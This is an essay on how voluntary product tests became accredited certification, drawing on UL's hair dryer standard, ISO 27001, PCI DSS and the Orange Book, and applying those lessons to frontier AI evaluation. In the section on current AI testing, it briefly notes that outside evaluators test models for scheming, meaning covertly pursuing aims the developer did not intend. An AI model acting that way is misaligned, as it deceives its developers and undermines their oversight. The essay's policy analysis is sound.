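# How Voluntary Industry Tests Become Accredited Certification, and What This Means for AI Evaluation

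## How tests, standards, certificates and accreditation fit together

A certificate is a written statement by an independent body that a product, process, organisation or person meets a published standard. Certificates support the safety marks on electrical appliances and companies' claims that they manage information security properly. Many began as informal tests that no law required. A laboratory or trade group devised a check, buyers or insurers started asking for it, and over the years it gained a written standard, approved testers and rules for withdrawing the result. AI evaluation may be at an early stage of a similar process. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, already run many AI evaluations, which test what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. But most of the system of standards, approved testers and withdrawal rules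 behind a safety mark does not yet exist for these evaluations.

The general name for that apparatus is conformity assessment, which ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines as demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes this vocabulary jointly with its electrical counterpart, the IEC. The terms are easier to follow with one appliance as an example.

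### One hair dryer, from laboratory to law

A hand-held hair dryer blows air over bare live wires, and people use it beside sinks and baths. If it falls into water, it can electrocute anyone who is holding it or reaches in to get it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) rule *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011) cites 110 reported deaths of this kind between 1980 and 1986, nearly 16 a year.

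The remedy is a circuit interrupter in the plug. *Substantial Product Hazard List* (Falvey, Chao and Pollitzer, 2010), a briefing for the commissioners, describes how it compares the current flowing into the dryer with the current flowing back. If the two differ by more than a few milliamperes (six at most), electricity is leaking, and a switch cuts the power. A test method is a repeatable procedure for measuring the interrupter's response. In outline, the tester puts a plugged-in dryer into water that has a path to ground and records whether the plug trips. The result is a reading, without a judgment about whether the dryer is acceptable.

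The verdict depends on a standard, a published document that states the requirement. UL, a private American safety organisation that began as Underwriters Laboratories, set the requirement for hair dryers in UL 859, its standard for household grooming appliances. From October 1987, a dryer had to protect the user if it fell into water while plugged in but switched off. From January 1991, it had to do so whether it was switched on or off. The requirement matters as much as the test, because a dryer that met the 1987 version could still have killed someone who dropped it into water while drying their hair.

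A laboratory runs the test and writes a report, but the report is not a certification. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes testing from attestation, the formal statement that the product meets the requirement. A certification body makes that statement after reviewing the evidence. Writing a standard and certifying products against it can be done by different organisations, although some do both. UL certifies hair dryers against its own standard, UL 859, and a competitor, Intertek, certifies them against the same standard under a different mark. When the commission proposed its rule in 2010, UL's directory listed 16 suppliers of compliant dryers and Intertek's listed another 42.

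An accreditor checks that laboratories and certifiers are competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. For example, IAS, an American accreditor, recognises a UL laboratory in Guangzhou, China, only for the services on an attached list (IAS, 2025), so a buyer has to read the list to know what the accreditation covers. Governments can also fill this role. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, recognises private laboratories for products used at work and continues to audit them (Carnahan and Phelps).

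The last link is someone who asks for the result. For hair dryers, the law did not do so until 2011, twenty years after the full UL requirement took effect, although CPSC staff had written to manufacturers in 2002 that they regarded unprotected dryers as a hazard. Congress had allowed such rules only for readily visible features already covered by a voluntary standard that had reduced injuries and had substantial compliance. CPSC estimated that more than 95 per cent of hair dryers on sale already complied. The rule uses UL's text, and *Products deemed to be substantial product hazards*, in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations, still lists dryers that fail section 5 of UL 859.

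Yet the rule does not require anyone to test or certify a hair dryer. It classifies unprotected hair dryers as a hazard and leaves manufacturers to work out how to show that theirs are safe. Pressure to test or certify often comes from retailers instead. According to Compliance Gate's trade guide *UL Standards for Importers and Amazon Sellers*, Amazon can refuse or remove listings for many electronics if the seller has no UL test report from an accredited laboratory, even where no law requires one.

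The chain appears to have saved lives. Reported hair dryer electrocutions fell to about ten a year in 1987–1990, fewer than two a year in 1991–1997, and three in total over the following decade. Some of that fall probably has other causes. Falvey and colleagues point to public warnings about using dryers near water, and to a 1975 change in the electrical code that put interrupters into new bathrooms. Electrocutions from all consumer products also fell, by 36 per cent between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s, but hair dryer deaths fell by more than 90 per cent over the same period, which is hard to explain without the standard.

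The immersion requirement did not address fire. CPSC also records five deaths in 2008 and 2010 from burns or from dryers that set fire to a couch or mattress, and a plug that trips on leaking current does not protect against these hazards. A certificate's scope is the exact product and properties it covers. A coverage gap is a risk that users assume the certificate covers but that its scope or tests leave out.

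### Who is doing the checking

Any of these checks can be done by three kinds of party, which ISO distinguishes by their relation to the product. In first-party assessment, the provider checks its own work and issues a statement called a declaration. Second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a retailer testing what it is about to stock. Third-party assessment is done by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product, and only this body's statement counts as certification.

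ISO's notes depart from ordinary usage in two ways. If the provider hires an outside consultant and controls the work, the assessment is still first-party, even when the consultant's name is on the report. A regulator that enforces consumer law can count as a second party, because it represents the users.

Carnahan and Phelps say that self-declaration generally suits products where a failure would do little harm, where false claims carry appropriate penalties, or where someone can get bad products off the market. Third-party certification costs more, and is worth the extra cost where those conditions are not well met.

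Certification is a judgement on a product, such as a hair dryer. Accreditation is a judgement on the organisations that assess the product. It demonstrates their "competence, impartiality and consistent operation", according to the ISO definition that ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification* reproduces. A certification scheme is the full set of rules for one certificate, from the standard and the test method to who may test and how a certificate ends. An accredited certifier can still issue a false pass, which is a certificate for a product that does not meet the requirement. Many schemes therefore add surveillance, which repeats some of the checks after the certificate is issued, sometimes on samples bought in shops.

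Each role has its own international rules:

- ISO/IEC 17025 covers laboratories, and asks whether they can produce valid results.
- ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that audit and certify management systems, meaning the way an organisation runs its affairs.
- ISO/IEC 17011 covers accreditors.

The difference between the second and third of these rules matters for the AI certificates already on sale, because a management-system certificate can be sound without establishing anything about a given product.

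### Who checks the accreditors

An accreditor itself declares that it meets ISO/IEC 17011, so the top of the chain is a first-party statement. Assessors from other accreditors check that statement by inspecting the accreditor, a process called peer evaluation. EA (2026), the European association of accreditors, reports that 44 of its 47 members have qualified for its mutual recognition agreement for at least one kind of work. It scheduled 21 peer evaluations for 2026 and had completed 12 by the end of June. An obvious weakness is that accreditors that inspect others will later be inspected themselves, which could encourage leniency. The main deterrent is probably that one lax member makes every member's mark less valuable.

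The International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2025) counted 7,513 accredited certifiers of management systems and 4,591 of products at the end of 2024. IAF was then the world body for certifiers, while its sister organisation ILAC dealt mainly with laboratories and inspection. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both and merged their two recognition agreements into one. Its letter to regulators, *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), offers a model clause, for use in laws and contracts, for accepting results from bodies whose accreditor has signed the agreement for the relevant standard and scope. The old IAF and ILAC marks can still be used until about January 2029.

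The merger was still incomplete in the spring of 2026. Germany's accreditor, DAkkS (2026), attended the April meeting in Prague as an observer, having said it would join only if the new body's statutes were changed. The Europeans wanted national law to take precedence over Global ACI's requirements and the organisation to be barred from competing in the market. EA (2026) reports that a revised text meets both demands, and members were due to vote on the amendments in June. DAkkS also points out that the agreement is not binding until a law or a contract refers to it, which the term "global recognition" tends to obscure.

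### How frontier AI is tested now

Developers do much of the testing themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large developers, describes a two-stage process. Internal teams first check whether a model has crossed a threshold linked to severe harm, such as substantial help with making biological weapons. If it has, they add safeguards, test them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. ISO calls this a first-party assessment, and it normally leads to a declaration.

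Outside evaluators work by arrangement with the developer. The Forum names METR, which tests how well models can carry out AI research on their own, and Apollo Research, which tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Such evaluators may recheck the developer's work, apply their own methods, or contribute expertise to the internal team. Helping the internal team would usually be first-party work under ISO's control rule. Rechecking the developer's work or applying separate methods could qualify as third-party assessment, but the evaluator may be only partly independent because the developer generally decides when to bring it in and how much to show it.

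Government institutes also test models, the best known being the UK's AI Security Institute. They resemble ISO's second party more than its third, because they act for the public, which will be affected by the product. Anyone with access to a model can also run published benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is close to a pure test method, since it produces a score but doesn't specify what score is good enough.

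Frontier AI has plenty of test methods but, unlike hair dryers, no agreed pass mark. The Forum says that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* found the same lack of standards among evaluators who work mainly for companies deploying AI. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Fathom that she helps the client define "good" in every engagement, and Shea Brown of BABL AI said that no hard standard sets out what sufficient testing looks like. This is as if each hair dryer manufacturer chose its own safe level of leakage, with help from the laboratory it was paying. Fathom is not neutral, since it wants to see an assurance profession built, but the industry's own account agrees with it on the facts.

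A few testers exist, but they have no shared rules on conflicts of interest, and accreditation for them is at an early stage. Brown would build accreditation first, because clients cannot tell from outside which testers can do the work. Nobody can certify that a frontier model meets a standard until there is one. Demand is patchy, although some laws have begun to call for outside audits.

The upper end of the chain is more developed than this suggests, because accreditors already exist and regularly take on new fields. Biobanks, which store biological samples for research, are a recent example. EA had trained evaluators ready in 2023, waited until 2025 for confirmation of the European standard, and by June 2026 had carried out six evaluations but not yet launched the agreement. This was slow, even though the field had had an international standard since 2018. For AI, DAkkS is helping to develop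 ISO/IEC 42007, a standard on conformity assessment of AI systems.

*Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, reports that certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature in other fields, so AI is not unusual in lagging. The report draws on interviews with experts from fields including aerospace, cybersecurity and medical devices. It still advises discussing certification early, so that the certificates and the standards fit each other.

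Turning a voluntary test into a certificate takes roughly seven steps. Somebody with leverage has to demand the test, because a developer has little reason to pay for a mark that no one asks about. Experts have to turn their judgement into written criteria, and the committee writing them needs protection against capture, which is control by parties who gain from weak or exclusionary rules. The scope then has to specify which version of the model is covered, with which safeguards, and for which use. Once the criteria and scope are set, an accreditor can approve testers against them, and somebody has to pay those testers without influencing the result. After that, the certificate has to stay accurate as the product changes.

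## Who makes a voluntary test worth passing: insurers, large buyers and card networks

Fire insurers, large companies and card networks have each made a voluntary check hard for many businesses to avoid, at first without a law behind them. Insurers paid for the electrical laboratory that opened in Chicago in 1894 and became UL. Seven large British companies helped write a 1993 code of security practice that grew into ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security. In 2001 Visa began enforcing security rules for merchants, which became the basis of the card industry's shared standard. The British history also includes an expensive scheme that almost nobody used, which gives some idea of what happens without demand.

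### Fire insurers and a laboratory in Chicago

The 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago used more than 100,000 electric bulbs, some of them in a building covered with cheap, flammable jute. According to Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, fires kept breaking out, and the city's fire insurers called in an electrical inspector named William Merrill. Insurers paid when a building burned, but they could not tell by looking whether a socket or cable was safe.

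Merrill set up a laboratory above a fire patrol station. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* records that he had two employees, $350 worth of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' associations. His first test, on 24 March 1894, was of an asbestos paper sold as insulation. Its maker claimed it would neither burn nor absorb water. Merrill found that it would not burn but did absorb water, which made it no good as insulation. UL had no published standard yet, and he relied on his own judgement. He and his staff ran 75 tests in the first year and about 1,000 in the first five.

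In 1898 the laboratory published a list of products it had approved. Under its 1901 charter, the company was to make contracts with manufacturers "respecting the recommendation thereof to insurance organizations". Manufacturers had a reason to want to be on the list, because a good report went to the insurers deciding whether to cover the buildings where the product would be used. The first written standard, for tin-clad fire doors, followed in 1903, nine years after the first test. UL Standards & Engagement's *Working for a Safer World, Building on 120 Years of Progress* (2023) describes that standard as still active.

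A list of approved products does not help someone looking at an extinguisher on a wall. In December 1903 more than 600 people died in a fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre, where the extinguishers proved useless. Merrill later described one as ten cents' worth of baking soda in a five-cent tin tube, sold for three dollars. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* says the disaster helped inspire UL's label service, which it dates to 1906. Wernick dates the first label, on a fire extinguisher, to 1905. The label service included regular factory inspections, so the mark covered the goods on sale as well as the sample in the laboratory.

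The service grew quickly. In a 1914 speech that Schulte (2012) reprints in *Fire Protection History-Part 91*, Merrill told fire protection specialists that UL's inspectors were working at about 1,000 factories. Manufacturers had used some 40 million labels in the previous year, up from a few thousand when the service began. Sixty per cent of UL's work now took place outside its laboratories. For some industries, UL also collected labelled goods that had been in use for months or years and tested them again.

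Insurers subsidised UL, now the standard example of a self-supporting safety mark, for 22 years. By 1916 manufacturers' fees covered its costs, and the insurers stopped supporting it directly.

Insurers had the most influence where an owner needed a policy for a particular item. In the early 1920s UL issued airworthiness certificates to 35 aircraft, and an owner could not insure an aircraft without one. Insurers had much less influence in the home. Electric irons went on sale in 1912 and became very popular, although the early models frequently started fires. UL did not list one until 1926, when a model with automatic temperature control passed its tests. People bought unlisted irons for those fourteen years, and their fire insurers probably did not know which irons they owned.

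Public authorities filled part of this gap. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, UL helped the national insurers' board develop building codes, and its engineers worked on early versions of the national electrical code. In the United States, a product needs approval from the public body with authority over the place where it will be used, such as a city inspection department. According to a second encyclopedia entry published alongside Wernick's, these bodies often require a test by UL or another laboratory first. UL itself objects when companies advertise their goods as "UL approved", because approval is the authority's job. US workplace rules went further and for some years named UL as an accepted laboratory, a privilege it later lost. Retailers also ask for a mark because they have to deal with returns, recalls and lawsuits. Amazon's demand for test reports is a recent example.

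### A British code that had to be rewritten

The second history began in the late 1980s, when Britain's Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) decided that a lack of security advice was holding companies back, according to Nash (2013), in *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 Launch Event*. The DTI brought in the British Standards Institution (BSI) and seven large companies to write some. BSI's *Information Security* (2002) names the seven as BOC, BT, Marks and Spencer, Midland Bank, Nationwide Building Society, Shell and Unilever. Companies of this size depend on many suppliers and partners, and one stated aim of the code they wrote was to give organisations confidence in dealing with each other. The code appeared in 1993, and BSI published it as a British Standard, BS 7799, in February 1995.

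It was a list of recommendations, so nobody could certify a company against it. Suppose the advice is that a company should regularly review who has access to its systems, and an auditor finds no review in two years. The company can answer that it considered the advice and decided against it, and because the text uses "should", the auditor has no failure to record.

NIST similarly concluded, in *International Standard ISO/IEC 17799:2000 Code of Practice for Information Security Management* (NIST, 2002), that the international edition of the code lacked detailed specifications for conformance and could not support a certification programme. According to the code itself, some of its controls might not apply to a given company, and the company might need others it did not contain, so an auditor could not have worked out how many items the company had to meet.

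BSI published a second part, written for auditors, in February 1998. MCP Magazine's *Security Advisor* (2002) reports that "should" became "shall" in many places, because certification needs absolute requirements to measure against.

A bank and a chemicals company need different protections, so changing the verb could not have been enough. The standard therefore makes a process compulsory. A company has to assess its risks, choose controls to deal with them, and record its choices in a "statement of applicability". In the 2005 text, controls from the standard's annex "shall be selected as part of this process as suitable". An auditor can then check that the risk assessment exists, that the choices follow from it, and that staff do what the documents describe. As a result, two companies with the same certificate may have quite different levels of security.

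ISO and the IEC adopted the second part as ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005. Out-Law News' *ISO 27001* reported at the time that the standard was meant to give suppliers and customers more confidence in each other.

### One standard, two certificates

Before that, the British government had tried to create a better certificate than there was demand for. *Resistance and power in a security certification scheme* (Silva, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) reconstructs what happened from documents and 14 interviews with people involved.

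Ordinarily, the national accreditor, UKAS, approved certification bodies, which sent their own employees to do the audits. DTI wanted a second route to BS 7799 certification, called c:cure, in which each auditor would also have to pass a personal assessment. DTI and BSI expected the stricter check on auditors to make c:cure the preferred brand, and UKAS liked the idea of competing schemes. DTI put £1 million into the project, and a minister launched it in April 1998.

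Three organisations obtained c:cure certificates in 1999, and the total reached ten by July 2000. The steering committee closed the scheme that October, citing low take-up and confusion between the two certificates. BSI's position was awkward throughout, because one of its units managed c:cure while BSI itself sold the cheaper alternative.

The ordinary certificate did much better. *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards* (Humphries, BSI, 2024) dates accredited certification to 1999. JIPDEC's *ISMS Journal (Issue 3)* (2004) reports that more than 600 companies in 37 countries had a certificate by April 2004. The reasons it gives include contractual duties and tender documents that required suppliers to meet the second part of BS 7799.

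ISO (2009) counted 9,246 certificates at the end of 2008. Global STD's *Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025), which reproduces the ISO survey, gives 96,709 certificates covering 179,877 sites for 2024. These counts show the general trend but are unreliable for comparing one year with the next, because they vary with the number of certification bodies that report (ISO, 2017). Humphries gives a much larger figure, more than 500,000 organisations over 25 years, which is hard to reconcile with the yearly counts unless it includes many organisations more than once.

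Silva and colleagues conclude that a scheme with little legitimacy may need coercion, and they suggest that regulation would have made c:cure widespread. They are probably right about c:cure, but the ordinary certificate spread for years mainly through contracts and tenders. Humphries notes that laws in many countries now refer to the standard too, so private buyers are no longer the only reason for its present size.

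### Card networks, which could insist from the start

When thieves steal card numbers from a shop's computers, the banks that issued the cards bear much of the cost, because they have to replace the cards and often refund fraudulent charges. The shop controls the security of the data but, without some further rule, pays only part of the cost of a theft.

Visa announced a security programme for merchants in 1999 and implemented it in 2001, according to the payments company Worldpay. MasterCard started its own the same year. Both required merchants, banks and payment processors to show that they complied, according to the practical guide *PCI DSS*. American Express and Discover added their own programmes, so a shop that took several kinds of card had to satisfy several sets of rules. In December 2004 Visa and MasterCard merged theirs into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or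 PCI DSS.

It has twelve basic requirements. Visa's *Security Standards* lists some that are far more concrete than a duty to assess risks. A merchant must maintain a firewall, replace default passwords on equipment, and encrypt card data sent over public networks. An assessor can check much of this by inspecting the machines.

Since September 2006 a separate body, the PCI Security Standards Council, has owned the standard. Five card companies founded it and share control equally. According to the Council's *Founding Members*, each of them builds the standard into its own compliance programme and recognises the assessors that the Council qualifies. This private arrangement is separate from the international chain of accreditors. Most smaller merchants complete a questionnaire about themselves instead of using an assessor. In ISO's terms, this is a first-party declaration. Many also have to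 hire an approved company to scan their systems, and researchers have found that some of these companies pass websites with serious flaws.

Visa and the other card companies kept the job of enforcing the standard rather than giving it to the Council. A merchant's contract is normally with its bank, which is accountable to the card network. If the merchant does not comply, the network can fine the bank, and the contract usually lets the bank pass the fine on to the merchant. As a last resort, the merchant can lose the ability to take cards, which few shops could survive.

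Even so, only 12 per cent of Visa's top tier, the merchants with the most card transactions, complied in March 2006, when Visa's programme was five years old, according to SC Magazine's *Taking stock of PCI five years on*. The article blames a lack of early buy-in for later breaches that resembled those of 2004 and 2005, when basic attacks were enough to get in. The network and its banks would also have lost a lot of business by cutting off a very large retailer, so the biggest merchants may have doubted that it would ever happen and felt little pressure to comply.

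Card terminals were a simpler case, because Visa could ask for a test of the device itself. In 1997 it first set requirements for the keypads on which customers enter their PINs. From January 2004, keypads used in shops had to be evaluated by a laboratory that Visa recognised, according to The Green Sheet's *PCI Timeline* (2008).

### Who loses money, and who can say no

The dates below count from the first organised practice in each case.

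| | UL | BS 7799 and ISO/IEC 27001 | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First practice | 1894: first test | 1993: code of practice | 2001: Visa's programme takes effect |
| Published standard | 1903 (9 years) | 1995 as advice (2 years), 1998 as requirements (5 years) | 2004 (3 years) |
| Approved testers | UL's own staff from 1894, factory inspectors from about 1905 | 1999 (6 years) | From 2006, through the Council (5 years) |
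| Contractual force | Early 1920s, for aircraft insurance (under 30 years) | By 2004, in contracts and tenders (11 years at most) | 2001 (immediate) |

UL took longest to reach contractual force, although it was also inventing much of the method as it went. It was accredited later still, in 1993, when Canada's national accreditor approved it as a certifier 99 years after UL's first test. The card networks had contractual force three years before their shared standard existed. These cases suggest that the pace depends less on how hard the standard is to write than on whether somebody can turn away a business that lacks the certificate, but three cases cannot establish a rule, particularly as all three standards survived.

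The power to refuse works best when whoever holds it also bears the loss. A fire insurer pays the claim, and it can decline the policy or charge more for it. In the card system, the issuing banks carried much of the loss and the network had the power to refuse, but their interests were close because Visa then belonged to its member banks. A company that shares data with a supplier is in a weaker position. It suffers if the supplier leaks the data, but it can take its business elsewhere only if there is another supplier. Governments can also act as large buyers, as they did when they began to insist on evaluated computers.

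A buyer who bears the loss has a reason to care whether the certificate is accurate. Anderson (2020), in *Assurance and Sustainability*, argues that security evaluations often ended up as a liability shield, especially in the public sector and in regulated industries such as banking. A lax certificate is enough for a manager who mainly wants protection from blame. Insurers have less reason to accept one, although Anderson describes their incentives as only somewhat aligned with good testing, since laboratories such as UL get much of their income from test fees. In his example of locks, insurance laboratories in some countries, including Germany, have withdrawn certificates as attackers' tools improved, but American ones appear reluctant to do so, perhaps because they fear lawsuits.

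Anderson's account of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's vein, shows what can happen when the person choosing a product does not bear the loss and nobody else uses a power to refuse it. He estimates that these pumps kill about as many people as cars do. Many of the deaths happen because staff misread or mistype a dose, and pumps sold under the same model name can have different keypads. The director who buys the pumps does not suffer for a bad choice, because the deaths are scattered and the hospital tends to blame the nurse. The US medicines regulator could refuse a pump, but usability is outside its remit, and it spends about half a day of engineering time on each device, all of it on paperwork. By comparison, Anderson's own team had two person-weeks to evaluate a burglar alarm for houses and small shops.

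Airlines face different pressures. A crash kills pilots along with their passengers, destroys an expensive aircraft and makes the front page. Airlines also pay to train pilots on each type of plane they fly. Boeing therefore designed the cockpits of its 757 and 767 to be so similar that a pilot trained on one could fly the other.

An AI certificate would need someone in the position of the fire insurer or the card network. That could be an insurer that covers losses from AI systems, a bank or government department that buys them, or a cloud company that decides which models to host. They all have some reason to worry about harms to customers, such as leaked data or an expensive mistake. They have much less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because most of the victims would be neither customers nor policyholders. Private demand for those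 tests looks more like demand in the market for infusion pumps than in the market for fire insurance.

### Signs that demand is too weak

Much of the evidence that c:cure would fail was available early. From the interviews, I think the best indicator was what buyers did when they wanted assurance.

A bank's security chief told Silva and colleagues that the bank's contracts already required its partners to meet BS 7799 or an equivalent and allowed the bank to audit them. The bank therefore had no use for the certificate, even though it took the standard seriously.

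The organisations that were going to sell c:cure certificates also expected little demand. DTI's targets were 20 to 30 certificates in the first year and 60 in the second. Lloyd's Register Quality Assurance, one of the first certification bodies, expected to issue no more than two in its first year. Another participant, the auditors' register IRCA, expected no more than ten before July 2000, and said it had been "dragged kicking and screaming" into the scheme. A sponsor should probably trust the forecasts of those who stand to earn the fees when they are far lower than its own.

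A shortage of testers is harder to interpret. BSI's unit sent out 500 information packs for auditors and had 40 applications by June 1999, but only 11 people had qualified at any level by that November. The scheme's managers called auditor registration "a frustrating bottleneck", so strict entry rules may have been holding back a healthy market. If so, companies should have been queuing for audits, but one consultant recalled only one client who was ready to go ahead. Three others dropped out because the benefits were unclear and because of the cost, which the consultant put at £3,000 to £5,000.

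c:cure also ran short of money. Within months of the launch, DTI decided that the scheme should pay for itself, partly through a 12 per cent share of audit fees. With so few audits, that share brought in little, and both IRCA and Lloyd's Register complained of losses. By contrast, Chicago's insurers had supported UL for 22 years before fees could cover its costs, and they had a financial interest in its results throughout.

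In a 1998 survey of 1,000 British organisations, only a quarter had heard of BS 7799 and 5 per cent planned to seek certification, yet the ordinary certificate against the standard later spread around the world. Customers had begun to write BS 7799 into contracts and tenders, and they accepted the ordinary certificate as proof, although it was cheaper than a c:cure certificate. UKAS told DTI that it could not stop certification bodies from issuing the ordinary certificate, so a company could win the same work without c:cure.

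## Turning expert judgement into written criteria: from the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

BS 7799 required a process and let each company choose its own protections. In the late 1970s the US Defense Department took on the harder task of writing down how secure a computer had to be. An evaluator would compare a commercial product with the criteria and give it a grade that any purchasing officer could use. The result was the Orange Book of 1983, named after the colour of its cover. European governments produced rival criteria called ITSEC, and at the end of the 1990s the Common Criteria replaced both.

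### From break-ins to a ladder of grades

By 1970 the armed forces were starting to share one computer among many users, some of whom had no clearance to see the secret files on it. One informal test of security was to ask experts to break in. Schaefer, who was chief scientist of the Defense Department's computer security centre when it wrote the Orange Book, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that these "tiger teams" always seemed to succeed. If a team found no flaw, the vendor advertised the fact, although a new team could usually break in within a couple of weeks. Repairs did not help much, because the patches tended to introduce new holes.

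A failed break-in was poor evidence that a system was secure, so researchers wanted to judge how the system was built. In July 1979 the Department held the first of a series of seminars with computer makers, according to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. That October Grace Nibaldi of MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, proposed seven levels of protection. The new centre opened at the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981 and turned her proposal into draft criteria.

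Some drafters wanted the criteria to be a menu from which a vendor would pick the requirements that suited its product. Roger Schell, the centre's deputy director, wanted a single scale on which each class included the requirements of every class below it. He argued that procurement officers know how to specify a purchase but cannot compare competing technical ideas, so they need one grade to ask for. Schell won, and he also persuaded the drafters to name a real or planned system for each class. The table gives some of those examples, with the number of evaluations Lipner counts in each class.

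| Class | What it added | Example offered in 1982 | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users log in and control who can read their files | Unix | 1 |
| C2 | The system logs what each individual does | RACF and ACF2, add-ons for IBM mainframes | 32 |
| B1 | The system enforces labels such as "Secret" | Honeywell's GCOS, with security added later | 28 |
| B2 | Labels cover everything, and designers look for hidden channels that could leak data | Honeywell's Multics | 6 |
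| B3 | Security code is separate from all other code | A redesigned Multics, never finished | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical methods show that the design fits the security rules | Honeywell's SCOMP | 4 |

A system that failed every class received a D. The biggest step was from C2 to B1. In the C classes, the owner of a file decides who may read it, but from B1 upwards, even the owner cannot pass a secret file to someone without clearance. The centre's staff called B1 "training wheels", because they expected vendors to start at C2 and move up as the market grew.

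The first public draft of the Orange Book, 43 pages long, appeared in May 1982, and the centre planned to publish the final version that October. Comments from industry and government filled file drawers. The final version came out in August 1983, four years after the first seminar, and was 117 pages long.

### When other people had to apply the words

The centre dropped the example systems from later drafts, so evaluators had to work out what each class meant without a known product to compare against.

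The first surprise came in 1984, when RACF received a C1, although the draft had listed it as an example of C2. Two insiders disagree about why. Lipner recalls that discussion at the time centred on leftover data. RACF did not ensure that a new file was free of data from a deleted one, and IBM's engineers thought ensuring this would slow the system too much. Schaefer, who handed IBM the certificate, says RACF missed C2 because IBM let its customers switch off the security log. Its competitor ACF2 received a C2 at about the same time, and RACF remained the only product ever rated C1.

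The draft also listed KVM/370, which divided one IBM mainframe into several virtual machines, as a candidate for A1. Schaefer says it met A1's requirements for design and proof. However, its security software could not detect what individual users did inside a shared virtual machine, so it would have failed a C-class requirement and received a D. The drafters could probably have found this problem before publication by grading their own examples against the final wording.

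Some of the trouble came from the Orange Book's vocabulary. Its writers had worked on the same projects for years and shared an understanding of phrases such as "named objects", which a C2 system had to protect. Many evaluators were recent graduates without that background. They had to decide, for instance, whether a channel that two programs used to exchange messages was a named object. If it was, the vendor had to add permissions and logging to every such channel; otherwise the product might pass unchanged. Evaluators and vendors also argued about how far login rules applied to operators in the machine room, who already had physical access to the tapes.

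In 1985 the centre opened an online forum for these questions, which had gathered more than 2,500 entries by 2000. One entry from March 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security", a definition that a vendor could not design a product to meet.

For a while evaluators asked the people who had written the criteria what they had meant, but they often disagreed with each other. The centre then started treating its decisions like case law. An interpretation could take from weeks to years, and according to Schaefer it always seemed to add a requirement, a pattern that became known as "criteria creep". Some vendors abandoned products because the hardware had become obsolete while they waited.

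Lipner gives design documentation as an example of the same drift. The Orange Book required little of it for C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on much more. Vendors hired contractors to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but were of no use to the vendors' own engineers. The evaluators reasonably said that they could not judge systems they did not understand. The people who wrote the Orange Book knew the leading systems well, and may not have noticed how much their own judgements depended on that knowledge.

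Other gaps appeared only when people used the criteria. B3 required a system to support lists of people barred from a file, but did not specify whether someone on both the barred list and the permitted list should have access.

The centre was slow to repair the text because it wanted the whole Defense Department to adopt the Orange Book as a standard. Until the department did so in December 1985, the centre's managers refused to reopen the wording in case that delayed agreement. Schaefer describes defending criteria he knew to be flawed as "a painful and bitter pill".

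### "C2 by '92"

Vendors did not move up to the higher security classes as the drafters had expected. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had been evaluated at B2 or above. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security evaluation that year because the market was too small. Commercial customers did not want the labels that B1 and higher classes required. Strict labelling caused problems even in the military, where a Navy experiment found that an email system built on it was almost unusable.

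Schell had designed the ladder for purchasing officers, but they used it in ways he had not expected. Many contracts specified A1 where B1 would have been enough, because customers wanted the best system they could buy. At least one demanded A2, a class the drafters had deleted because nobody knew how to meet it. One officer refused to let the Air Force ask for B2, arguing that only Multics had that grade and the tender would be anticompetitive.

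In 1987 a new government policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the centre adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". According to Lipner's yearly totals, the centre completed between two and four evaluations a year from 1984 to 1991, six in 1992 and five in 1993. It completed 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995, then between three and six a year after that.

Lipner reads this as a sign that the policy worked, and he is probably right, although most of the growth came after the date in the slogan. Some delay is not surprising, because an evaluation could take two or three years. The totals also overstate the number of products, because they include new versions of systems that had already passed. Government buyers soon found it hard to buy a commercial operating system that had not been through a C2 evaluation.

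It is less clear that the grade made those buyers safer. Schneier (2001), in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*, points out that Windows NT's C2 rating held only for a machine with no network connection and no removable media. Schaefer and his colleagues could not persuade the centre's director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any commercial product on the centre's approved list.

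### Vendors start to choose the laboratory

Under the Orange Book, the NSA tested products at the taxpayer's expense. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson compares this to insurance, because the party that relied on the result also ran the test. But delays meant that evaluated products were always out of date.

The American scheme was open only to American vendors, so other countries built their own. Anderson says European governments designed ITSEC to help their defence contractors compete with American suppliers. Under ITSEC, the vendor arranged the evaluation with a licensed commercial laboratory. Anderson calls this a "pernicious innovation", because vendors looked for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest. In theory a laboratory that cut corners could lose its licence, but he says none ever did.

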